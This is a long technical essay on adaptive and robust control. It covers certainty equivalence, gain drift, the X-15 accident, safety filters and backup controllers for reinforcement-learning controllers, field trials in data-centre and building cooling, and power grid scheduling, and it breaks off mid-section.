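The most direct kind of adaptive controller repeats three steps. It first estimates a by least squares from all past data:

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_s x(s)\,[x(s+1)-u(s)]}{\sum_s x(s)^2}$$

It then computes the best gain for this estimate, here k = â, and applies u = −âx. The next measurement improves the estimate. Computing the gain as if the current estimate were exact is called *certainty equivalence*, and it amounts to nominal optimization repeated at every step. *Adaptive Control* (2024) says that Rudolf Kalman probably introduced this kind of scheme in 1958, for digital process control.

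Learning adds little to the variance of x in this example. After t steps, the error in â has a standard deviation of about 1/√t, which raises the variance of x by about 1/t. Once the estimate is roughly right, these increases add up to only about 14 over a million steps, compared with a total variance of a million.

Adaptation is easy here because the noise keeps moving x, so every step provides new information, and because the designer knows exactly how strongly u acts. Suppose instead that x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t) with a and b both unknown, and that the controller aims to minimize the average of x² + u². If a and b are both 1, the best gain is 0.62. A controller that estimates a = 0.76 and b = 0.20 will choose a gain of 0.30. With this gain, the false model and the true system both give x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + w(t), so more data will never correct the estimates, and the average of x² +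 u² will stay 32% above its minimum.

To correct such a false model, the controller has to vary u in order to learn. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace this idea to Alexander Feldbaum's *dual control* of 1960, in which each action has to balance probing against caution, because probing improves the model but disturbs the system. Engineers call a signal *persistently exciting* if it keeps varying enough to identify all the unknown parameters.

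### How adaptive gains drift

Some adaptive controllers skip the model and adjust the gain directly. Take the continuous-time system ẋ = x + u + w with u = −θx and the rule

$$\dot\theta = x^2$$

If there is no disturbance, θ rises until the feedback is strong enough to bring x to zero, then stops. The designer doesn't need to know how unstable the system is. But with persistent noise, x never stays at zero, and since x² cannot be negative, θ can only rise.

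This is harmless in the model, which is stable for every θ above 1. But a real loop with a delay of 0.1 time units becomes unstable at θ ≈ 15. With white noise of unit intensity, the gain θ rises from 2.4 to this value in about 50 time units. For the first half of that time, the variance of x falls, so an operator would think the controller was improving.

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein published counterexamples of this kind in 1982 and 1985. The designer models a system as 2/(s+1), but the true system also contains a fast component, 229/(s²+30s+229), which barely affects slow motions. In the model, the loop is stable at any negative feedback gain, but the true loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 17. In their simulations, fast sinusoidal commands or small persistent disturbances drove the adaptive gains up until the loop became unstable. The stability proofs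 of the time assumed that no such component or disturbance existed.

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the remedies into two groups. One keeps the adaptation rule and requires persistently exciting commands. The other changes the rule, for example by stopping adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or by adding a leak that pulls the gain back. With a leak, the rule in the example above could become θ̇ = x² − 0.05θ, which would hold θ near 4.6. *Projection* stops the gain at a preset limit. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for a certain class of neglected dynamics and demonstrates this on the Rohrs counterexample.

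These remedies require some of the knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace. A limit on θ helps only if it is below 15, so the designer needs a bound on the delay. In effect, projection adds an uncertainty set to the adaptive controller.

### The X-15 accident

In the 1960s, NASA and the US Air Force flew an adaptive controller, the MH-96, on the third X-15 rocket plane. Control surfaces act weakly in thin air and strongly in dense air, so the right gain varies greatly during a flight. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected oscillation in a certain frequency range, then lowered them. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reports that pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two X-15s, which had standard fixed-gain systems. The advantage was clearest during re-entry, when flight conditions changed most.

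On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly yawed off course and later went into a spin, at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5 according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014). The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. The MH-96 then began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds later the aircraft started to break up.

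Researchers disagree about how much the adaptive controller was to blame. Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof could. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with the modern design. This conclusion depends on whether an 80% loss resembles the fault's actual effect, and their simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

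Barshi and colleagues identify the untested experiment as the trigger and think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when malfunctions appeared. But they also find that the oscillations caused the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented them by switching off the MH-96, which was already known to be prone to oscillation near maximum gain.

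*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. A single accident is little evidence of how often such controllers fail, but it does show that a controller can work well for dozens of flights and still have a dangerous failure mode outside normal conditions. NASA (2015) reports that engineers explained the oscillation with a classical pencil-and-paper technique, and that designers relying only on simulation might have missed it.

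### Certainty equivalence against robust design

Recent theory compares adaptive and robust methods on the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which is LQG control with exact measurements of every state. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean et al., 2017) estimates the model from data, bounds its error by some ε, and designs a controller for the worst system within the bound. The exact worst-case problem is intractable, so the paper solves an approximation.

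Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse what happens if the designer ignores ε and trusts the estimate. For small enough errors, they show that

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; C_1\,\varepsilon \;\;\text{(robust)}, \qquad \text{extra cost} \;\le\; C_2\,\varepsilon^2 \;\;\text{(certainty equivalence)}$$

The square appears because the average cost is flat at its minimum, as in the H-infinity example. But certainty equivalence is guaranteed to stabilize the system only when ε is much smaller.

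The one-state system shows both effects. Suppose b = 1 is known, the estimate of a is â = 1, and the cost per step is x² + u². The robust gain in the table minimizes the worst-case cost over the possible values of a.

| Possible error in â | Cost if â is exact, certainty equivalence | Cost if â is exact, robust | Worst case, certainty equivalence | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
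| 0.3 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 2.58 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 6.22 | 2.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.00 | unstable | 3.92 |

The choice of controller hardly matters when the error is at most 0.1, but the robust design is clearly safer when the error is 0.5 or more. The table also suggests that the linear bound can overstate the robust controller's extra cost. Under an exact estimate, that extra cost grows quadratically, rising about ninefold when the possible error triples from 0.1 to 0.3. Still, Mania and colleagues report that in the experiments by Dean and colleagues, too, certainty equivalence did better than robust control with small errors and worse with moderate ones.

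An engineer can't use the proofs to decide when to switch because their bounds are too conservative. For a = b = 1, the bound by Mania and colleagues guarantees stability only for errors below about 0.0003, even if its unspecified constant is as low as 1. The actual loop stays stable when a increases by up to 0.62.

Noisy or incomplete measurements make the problem harder. In *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020) prove a linear bound for a robust design when the system is stable without control. Mania and colleagues prove a quadratic bound for certainty equivalence, but it holds only when the error is below a limit that depends on the system. Doyle's 1978 counterexample shows that this limit can be arbitrarily small.

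If the controller keeps learning as it runs, theorists measure its regret, the extra cost over T steps compared with the best controller for the true system. Suppose that it adds random probing of variance σ² to its control signal. The probing itself costs about Tσ² in total and reduces the model error to about 1/(σ√T). Multiplying the extra cost per step by T gives

$$\text{robust: } \frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma} + T\sigma^2, \qquad \text{certainty equivalence: } \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2$$

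With the best choice of σ, regret grows as T^(2/3) for the robust bound and as √T for certainty equivalence. Over a million steps, this is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no method can improve on the √T rate in general. The best possible regret grows as d_u√(d_x T), where d_u and d_x are the numbers of control inputs and states, and simple random probing achieves it. They leave open whether a version of the problem that demands robustness would need more sophisticated probing.

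These rates describe the long run, once the controller has a model good enough to keep the system stable. A robust design is more useful before then. Dean and colleagues also tested a design that minimizes the nominal cost but requires stability for every system within the error bound. Mania and colleagues explain that this requirement stops affecting the design once the bound is small enough, so the controller automatically becomes the certainty-equivalent one.

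### Regret against a controller that knows the future

*Regret-optimal control* assumes that the model is known and compares the controller with a clairvoyant one that knows all future disturbances. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020) looks for the controller that minimizes

$$\max_w \frac{\text{cost}(w) - \text{clairvoyant cost}(w)}{\|w\|^2}$$

where ‖w‖² is the disturbance energy. The designer finds it by the same search over trial values as in H-infinity control. For the system with a = b = 1 and rules of the form u = −kx, the criteria lead to different gains:

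| Gain k | Average cost | Worst cost per unit of energy | Worst regret per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (lowest average cost) | 1.62 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| 0.88 (lowest worst regret) | 1.80 | 2.29 | 1.48 |
| 1 (lowest worst cost) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

A gain of 1 has a cost of 2 per unit of disturbance energy, whatever the disturbance. Against a steady push, even the clairvoyant controller has a cost of 1, so half of the cost of 2 is unavoidable. Against a push that changes direction at every step, the clairvoyant controller's cost is only 0.2, so the gain of 1 has a regret of 1.8. A controller that minimizes the worst regret gives up some protection against steady pushes, where no controller could do very well, to do better against alternating ones.

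This agrees with the aim of *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021), which is to balance H2 and H-infinity control. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon* (2023) notes that the regret-optimal controller can still be too cautious when disturbances are random, so it limits the adversary to distributions near a reference. *Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (2022) adds hard limits on states and control signals. More recently, *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* acknowledged that the more balanced performance may come with a higher worst-case expected cost. An operator who must stay below a fixed loss should therefore minimize the worst-case cost instead.

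### When the system changes after the set has shrunk

A controller can also keep an uncertainty set for its model and shrink it as data arrive. In the original example, if only the parameter a is unknown, a 95% interval after t steps is roughly â ± 2/√t. After 16 steps its half-width is 0.5, and the worst variance within it is 4/3. After 100 steps the half-width is 0.2 and the worst variance is 1.04. A controller that recomputes the interval at every step needs a somewhat wider one, because the true value could fall outside the interval at any of those steps.

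If the noise never exceeds 1 in size, each step instead gives an interval that is guaranteed to contain a. For instance, if x goes from 4 to 5 with u = 0, a must lie between 1 and 1.5. The controller keeps only the values of a compatible with every step so far, so the set of possible values can never grow.

Both methods assume that a stays constant. Suppose that a is 0.5 for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 1.5. Both values lie in the interval that the rule u = −x was designed for, but a controller that has learned a = 0.5 now uses a gain that is off by 1. The table shows approximate average behaviour for several controllers.

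| Controller | Variance before the jump | Peak variance after it | Steps until variance is back to 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain of 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Learns from all data | 1.00 | 8.4 | 500 |
| Learns from about the last 50 steps | 1.01 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Learns from all data, gain kept between 0.7 and 1.3 | 1.04 | 2.8 | 550 |
| Learns from about the last 50 steps, gain kept between 0.7 and 1.3 | 1.04 | 2.6 | 20 |

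The controller that uses all its data recovers slowly because 1,000 old observations outweigh the new ones. Giving old data less weight raises the variance before the jump by only 1% and makes recovery about 25 times as fast. But the controller then also loses information about rare conditions, and it needs enough variation in its recent data to keep its estimate accurate.

The comparison reverses if a jumps to 2.2, outside the original interval. With the fixed gain, the deviation keeps growing by 20% per step. The controller that learns from all data lets x reach a typical size of about 18, then brings it under control. If it had learned from 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, x would grow about ten times as large before the new data outweighed the old. Whether the system survives that long depends on its physical limits. For example, actuator limits can make an unstable aircraft unrecoverable.

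### Keeping a fixed controller underneath

Limiting the learned gain, as in the last two rows of the table, combines the two approaches. Before the jump, the limits preserve most of the benefit of learning, with a variance of 1.04 instead of 1.33. They also keep the loop stable for every a between 0.5 and 1.5, even if the estimate is completely wrong. But with a gain of at most 1.3, the controller cannot stabilize a system with a above 2.3, however well it learns.

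*Gain scheduling* handles changes that designers can predict. They compute a table of gains in advance for different conditions, such as speeds and altitudes, and the controller switches between them according to its measurements. The controller needs no time to learn, but it cannot correct errors in the table. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky add an adaptive component for such errors and prove that all signals stay bounded if the commands change slowly enough. Some condition of this kind is necessary because switching between gains can make a system with several states unstable, even if each gain alone would keep it stable.

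NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses a similar combination. In VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, a gain-scheduled controller does most of the work, and an adaptive part multiplies its commands by a factor k_T. Ignoring the limits on k_T, the adaptation rule is approximately

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\dot k_T = K_e y_e - K_s y_s - (k_T - 1)$$

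The first term raises the factor when the rocket responds too sluggishly compared with a reference model. The second lowers it when high-frequency oscillations appear, an idea the designers took from the X-15 and a related aircraft. The last term pulls the factor back towards 1, like the leak that stopped θ from drifting. In the early design, k_T could vary only between 0.5 and 2, which matches the usual gain-margin guideline. If the fixed controller tolerates this range of gains, an adaptation error should not destabilize it. The engineers still had to check that rapid changes within the range were safe.

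VanZwieten and colleagues argue that rockets need an adaptive component in their controllers because modelling errors have caused some to fail. A Conestoga rocket was lost in 1995 after engineers misjudged the frequency at which it would bend. The controller reacted to the bending until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid. They think an adaptive component might have prevented this loss and two others, but nobody can test that on the actual flights.

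In high-fidelity simulations, the adaptive part increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, or a factor of about 1.8. NASA also tested it on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion in 95 runs, some with deliberately severe conditions. On the rocket's first flight, in November 2022, k_T stayed within 10% of 1 except briefly in one axis as the boosters burned out. The flight therefore showed that the adaptive part does no harm when the rocket behaves as expected. The evidence that it could save a failing rocket comes from the simulations and the jet tests.

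## Learned controllers with robust safety guarantees

The adaptive part of the Space Launch System's controller changes a single number, so engineers could bound it by keeping that number between 0.5 and 2. A neural network that runs a cooling plant can have thousands of adjustable weights, and nobody knows which ranges are safe. Engineers often train such networks by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the controller tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, for example for using little energy. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantee for RL that learns without a model of the system.

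The usual remedy is to restrict the network's actions rather than its weights. A filter can correct each proposed action, a supervisor can switch to a backup controller, a predictive controller can plan with a safety margin, or the network's final step can make every action stabilizing.

### Filtering each action

Suppose that x is the temperature of a server room on a scale where 1 is the limit, and that a warmer room needs less cooling energy. The controller changes the temperature by u, and disturbances change it by w:

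$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad |w(t)| \le 0.2$$

The next temperature is at most x + u + 0.2, so a *safety filter* permits any u up to 0.8 − x and replaces any larger u with the nearest permitted value. At x = 0.6, it leaves a proposed change of 0.1 unchanged and reduces a change of 0.5 to 0.2.

The proof that x never exceeds 1 has two steps. First, every permitted action keeps the next temperature at or below 1 for every allowed disturbance. Second, a permitted action exists from any temperature up to 1, if the plant can cool the room by at least 0.2 per step. Control engineers call a set of states with this second property *control invariant*. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained.

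The drawback is that the planned temperature must stay 0.2 below the limit. The filter also protects only against disturbances up to the assumed size. A disturbance of 0.5 can raise the room from 0.8 to 1.3, and the filter then requires a change of −0.5. If the plant can manage only −0.2 and disturbances of 0.2 keep arriving, the temperature stays at 1.3.

A *control barrier function* generalizes this filter. It is a function b(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, here b(x) = 1 − x. The filter lets b shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. With the worst disturbance included, this gives

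$$u \le \gamma\,(1-x) - 0.2$$

Setting γ = 1 gives the original rule. With γ = 0.5, the temperature can rise only to 0.6 without disturbances. This uses more energy, but a disturbance of 0.5 then raises the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.3, unless earlier disturbances have warmed the room.

For a system with many states, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Finding b is harder. Schoellig and colleagues explain that *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* can compute the largest safe set, but on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 grid points per state, three states need a million points and six need a trillion. A barrier function usually takes less computation to find, but it usually covers only part of the largest safe set, so the filter blocks some actions that would have been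 safe.

### Switching to a backup

A state can be within its limits and still lead to an unavoidable violation. Suppose a water tank must not fill above level 1, and its valve can change the inflow by at most 0.1 per step. If the level is 0.8 and the inflow is 0.2, the tank reaches 1.0 in the next step. The valve can only reduce the inflow to 0.1 by then, so the level rises to 1.1 one step later.

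*Model predictive shielding* avoids such states by simulating a backup controller, which here closes the valve as fast as possible. Suppose the level is 0.5, the inflow is 0.2, and the network proposes to raise the inflow to 0.3. The next level would be 0.7, and even if the backup closed the valve from then on, the tank would fill to 1.3. The supervisor therefore rejects the proposal and lets the backup close the valve. The tank stops filling at 0.8.

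A *predictive safety filter* instead searches for the smallest correction that still leaves a safe path. It would keep the inflow at 0.2, because closing the valve from the next step onwards stops the tank filling at exactly 1.0. The tank gets more water, but the filter has to solve an optimization problem over several steps, whereas shielding needs only a simulation. For nonlinear systems, the optimization problem can be hard to solve in the available time.

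*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that engineers typically use backup policies with RL. Such a policy is only useful if someone has verified that it works from every state in which the supervisor may switch to it. The switch should also be automatic, unlike on the X-15, where the pilot had to turn off the adaptive controller.

### Planning inside a tube

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again with new measurements. The robust version surrounds the planned path with a *tube* that contains every path the disturbances could cause. For the server room, let z be the planned temperature and v the planned change. The controller applies

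$$u = v - (x - z)$$

The correction removes the previous deviation from the plan, so only the latest disturbance remains, and x stays within 0.2 of z. The plan must therefore keep z at or below 0.8. It must also leave room for the correction, so if the plant can change the temperature by at most 0.5 in either direction, the plan can use only 0.3.

Learning can make the tube narrower. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = (1+δ)x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the engineer at first knows only that δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. As long as x stays between −1 and 1, the uncertainty in δ adds at most 0.1 to the disturbance, so the tube extends 0.3 to each side. If the engineer later learns from data that δ is at most 0.02 in size, the tube shrinks to 0.22 on each side and the room can run warmer. More data cannot reduce it below 0.2, because the disturbance w(t) remains.

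*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) develops such a method for linear systems with bounded disturbances. A homothetic tube keeps the same cross-sectional shape along the path but can change in size. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) also allows for unknown model parameters. Its tube covers all the uncertainties together, and its error bounds for the estimated parameters hold after a finite number of observations.

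### Projecting the network's output

Filters and tubes keep a system within limits, but Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) guaranteed stability instead in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*. They start with a *Lyapunov function* V(x), which measures distance from the target and can be computed with robust control methods. Before each action, they move the network's output to the nearest action that makes V fall at a set rate under any allowed disturbance.

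Take the unstable system ẋ = x + u + w with a disturbance of at most 0.5|x|. With V = x² and a required decay rate of 0.2, the condition is

$$2x(x+u+w) \le -0.2\,x^2 \quad\text{for every allowed } w$$

For positive x, the worst disturbance is 0.5x, so u must be at most −1.6x. At x = 1, the projection changes a proposed action of −1 to −1.6 and leaves −3 unchanged. The projection is part of the network during training, so training can account for its effect. A filter added after training may keep overriding the network, which was trained without it.

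Donti and colleagues tested the method in five simulated systems, with runs of 2 to 10 seconds. The table compares their RL version with a robust linear controller that has the same stability guarantee. The losses combine deviations and control effort. In the worst case, an adversary picks the most harmful disturbances.

| System | Average loss, linear | Average loss, projected network | Worst-case loss, linear | Worst-case loss, projected network |
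|---|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic system | 253 | 33 | 1,009 | 2,321 |
| Second synthetic system | 199 | 80 | 1,900 | 1,669 |
| Pole on a cart | 10.2 | 8.4 | 42.2 | 16.3 |
| Quadcopter | 13.8 | 8.3 | 64.8 | 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 8.91 |

The projected network had a lower average loss in all five systems and remained stable under the worst disturbances. The same RL method without projection did about as well or better on average, but it became unstable in three of the five systems under those disturbances. A network trained against an adversary also became unstable in both synthetic systems, so this training was not a substitute for the projection.

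But stability does not limit the loss. In the microgrid, which controls a storage device and a solar inverter, the projected network cut the average loss by 16% but made the worst-case loss nine times as large. This may be because the stability condition allows overly strong responses. In the one-state example, the condition u ≤ −1.6x sets a minimum strength for the response but no maximum, so it also permits u = −100x, which takes enormous control effort. As with the drifting adaptive gain, a delay of 0.1 time units would make this loop unstable at a gain of about 15, and the projection would not prevent such a gain. An operator worried about rare large losses would have to limit the action and include the delay in the model.

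### What each method requires

All four methods need a model and a bound on the model's error. They differ in what else an engineer must supply and in the computation each step requires.

| Method | Also needed in advance | Proved within the assumed bounds | Computation at each step | Main loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | A valid barrier function | The state stays in the safe set | One small optimization | Weaker actions near the limit |
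| Backup switch | A verified backup controller | The limits hold | Simulation of the backup | Full backup action where a small correction might do |
| Tube-based MPC | A correcting feedback rule and a safe set for the end of each plan | The limits hold and a valid plan always exists | Optimization over the whole plan | Tighter limits and a smaller usable actuator range |
| Projected network | A Lyapunov function | Deviations shrink at the set rate | A formula or a small convex problem | Fewer actions to choose from |

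The computing loads in the table are for the simplest versions. A backup switch that allows for disturbances, for example, has to check every path they could cause, not just one.

### Bounds estimated from data

A disturbance bound such as 0.2 usually has to come from data. *Conformal prediction* gets one from the ranks of past prediction errors. If the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among n past errors, it exceeds the largest of them with probability at most 1/(n+1), so a bound that holds with 99.9% probability requires at least 999 past errors.

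A *Gaussian process* predicts an unknown function, such as the effect of a fan speed on temperature, and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The deviation grows with distance from past observations. How fast it grows depends on the *kernel*, a formula the engineer chooses for how similar the function's values are at nearby points. Suppose there is one exact observation and the prior standard deviation is 1. At a distance of 0.5 from that observation, a standard kernel for a function that varies over lengths of about 2 gives a deviation of 0.25. If the function really varies over lengths of about 0.5, the deviation should be 0.80, so the controller's safety margin is less than a third of what it should be.

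Even a correct bound for one step can give only a weak guarantee for a whole run. Suppose the disturbances in the server room are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the controller always plans for a temperature of 0.8. The room then exceeds its limit in 2.3% of steps, but the probability of at least one violation in 100 steps is 90%. Reducing that probability to 1% requires a margin of 0.37. If the standard deviation later doubles, the probability rises to 96% even with the larger margin.

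Some RL methods limit only the expected total violation. A limit of 0.1 then permits a violation of 100 in one run out of 1,000, so such a constraint gives little protection against rare, large violations.

A learned controller can itself cause a distribution shift, because it takes actions that the old controller never took. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane report this problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never varied in the historical data. Networks trained on these data often ignored those settings and still predicted the past accurately. A conformal bound based on those small errors would have been misleading for new settings. Luo and colleagues found the flaw by changing one setting at a time and checking whether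 the predictions changed as engineers expected.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system saved about 40% of cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that this figure later drew criticism because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

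In August 2018, Google announced that the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* says that staff supervised its operation. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then verified the settings, according to Google's explanation quoted in ITWeb, and this check amounts to a safety filter.

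A news report on MacSurfer gave Google's figures for the savings as 12% initially and around 30% after nine months. In the later trials by Luo and colleagues, savings depended strongly on the weather. Nine months include different seasons, so the rise does not show how much the system had learned.

### Trials in data centres and buildings

The best-documented trials took place elsewhere. Luo and colleagues adapted the Google system to a university's cooling plant and a mixed-use commercial building. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, controlled the heating of an occupied house in Indiana.

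| Trial | Comparison | Duration | Energy saved | Limits and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, two sites | Old controller on alternate days | 3 months per site | 9% (university), 13% (commercial building) | Violations about as frequent as under the old controller |
| Zhan and colleagues, data centre | Existing operation | 2,000 hours in total | 14–21% | No violations reported |
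| Mulayim and colleagues, house with MPC | Constant thermostat setting | 1 month | 18.1% | Acceptable comfort |
| Mulayim and colleagues, house with RL | Constant thermostat setting | 1 month | 20.9% | Three reports of discomfort |

Luo and colleagues ran the trials with the strongest design. They left out the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had also tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings over an average plant might be larger.

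Their controller generated about 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes, all of which satisfied 59 hard constraints. A group of neural networks then predicted energy use and 24 constrained quantities, such as water temperatures. The controller discarded a combination if

$$\text{mean prediction} + \alpha \times \text{standard deviation across the networks} > \text{limit}$$

This works like a filter, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions. If all the networks make the same mistake, the standard deviation of their predictions stays small. The building's management system checked the actions again, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the old controller took over when no action was safe. These layers probably protected the buildings better than the networks' estimates of their own errors did. Sensors also drifted during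 the trials, which would mislead a filter and a backup switch as much as the networks.

The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment ran close to capacity. A cooling system is most likely to fail its users under those conditions, but the trials ran mostly in milder months. The survey describes the evidence as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout".

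Zhan and colleagues trained their controller on past records only, so it did not have to experiment on the live data centre. The limit on the cold-aisle temperature T appears in the reward as a penalty proportional to

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-\text{limit}}\big)$$

This term is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The penalty discourages violations, but large enough energy savings could outweigh it, so it doesn't guarantee that the temperature stays within the limit in any given hour. The evidence for safety is the trial, which is weak evidence for a data centre that tolerates no violations. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 13 a year.

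In the Indiana house, the 95% confidence intervals for savings ran from 4.4% to 30.9% for MPC and from 2.6% to 38.3% for RL, so the trial does not show that either method saves more. RL also kept the house cooler, which reduces heating energy without improving efficiency. RL's advantage was its shorter setup time, which Mulayim and colleagues estimate at about six days for another house, compared with nine for MPC. Before this trial, published RL tests in homes totaled only 43 days.

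### Checking the reported savings

In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests in homes and commercial buildings. They judged that 71% of the tests used protocols that could make the results unreliable. The remaining tests cut costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Only 13 of the papers reported the costs of installing and running the controllers or discussed related problems, so the net savings are largely unknown.

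One common error is to test a controller in a few rooms and ignore its effect on the others. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a building during a five-day cold spell. A new controller let one quarter of the building cool down and appeared to save 1.83 dollars there. But heat flowed in from the rest of the building, where heating costs rose by 1.21 dollars, so the true saving was 0.62 dollars.

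If energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the relative error has a simple formula:

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\text{heat flow per degree to neighbouring rooms}}{\text{heat flow per degree to the outdoors}}$$

In the example, the ratio is 90/45, so the apparent saving is three times the true one. For a room with no outside walls, none of the apparent saving is real. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the earlier review, 46 covered tests on only part of a building, and none of these explicitly corrected for this heat flow. Data centres need a similar check, because opening the valve of an air-cooling unit can make the chillers that supply its cold water work harder.

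### From trials to routine operation

Few learned controllers have gone beyond such trials. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for heating and cooling, of which only 4% describe field tests, and they report that neither method is widely used in industry. For data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

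Energy companies and telecom operators have put some learned controllers to use. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a gas turbine controller that Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA developed in 2019, and a system that cools equipment at sites of the Canadian company TELUS. Their use alone does not show how much these controllers save or how often they violate constraints.

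Published field results seem to be scarcer still for water networks and for voltage control on power grids. The microgrid test by Donti and colleagues is a simulation with two-second runs. Operators of a cooling plant have minutes to notice a bad setting and return to the old controller, but a voltage problem can spread before anyone reacts. We therefore can't infer much about how a learned voltage controller would behave from the good safety record of the cooling trials.

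## Robust methods in power grid scheduling and dispatch

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, but large power plants need hours to start. Grid operators therefore plan in two steps. In *unit commitment*, usually a day ahead, they choose which generators to switch on in each hour. In *dispatch*, typically every five minutes, they set the output of the generators that are running. Dispatch is a form of *recourse*, a decision made after the operator sees the actual load. It can use only the generators that the commitment made available. The main uncertainty is the *net load*, demand minus wind and solar output.

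Most operators commit generators for a single forecast and add *reserves*, spare capacity that can produce power at short notice. They also follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one of its N components, such as a generator or a transmission line. If three plants produce 500, 300 and 200 MW, the grid needs 500 MW of spare capacity outside the largest plant.

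The N-1 rule is a worst-case method that is much older than robust optimization. It uses no probabilities, and its uncertainty set contains every outage of a single component, like a budget set with Γ = 1. The N-k rule allows k outages at once, so it has far more cases to check. A grid with 312 generators has 312 single-generator outages but about 24 billion combinations of five. If only total capacity mattered, an operator would only need to check the loss of the k generators with the largest output, but full transmission lines can make another combination worse. Transmission limits also affect reserves, since 500 MW of spare capacity does not help a city if the line to it is full.

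### Committing generators before nature chooses the loads

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, brought forecast errors into the commitment decision itself. Three of the five researchers worked at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. Their model has two stages, with nature's move between them:

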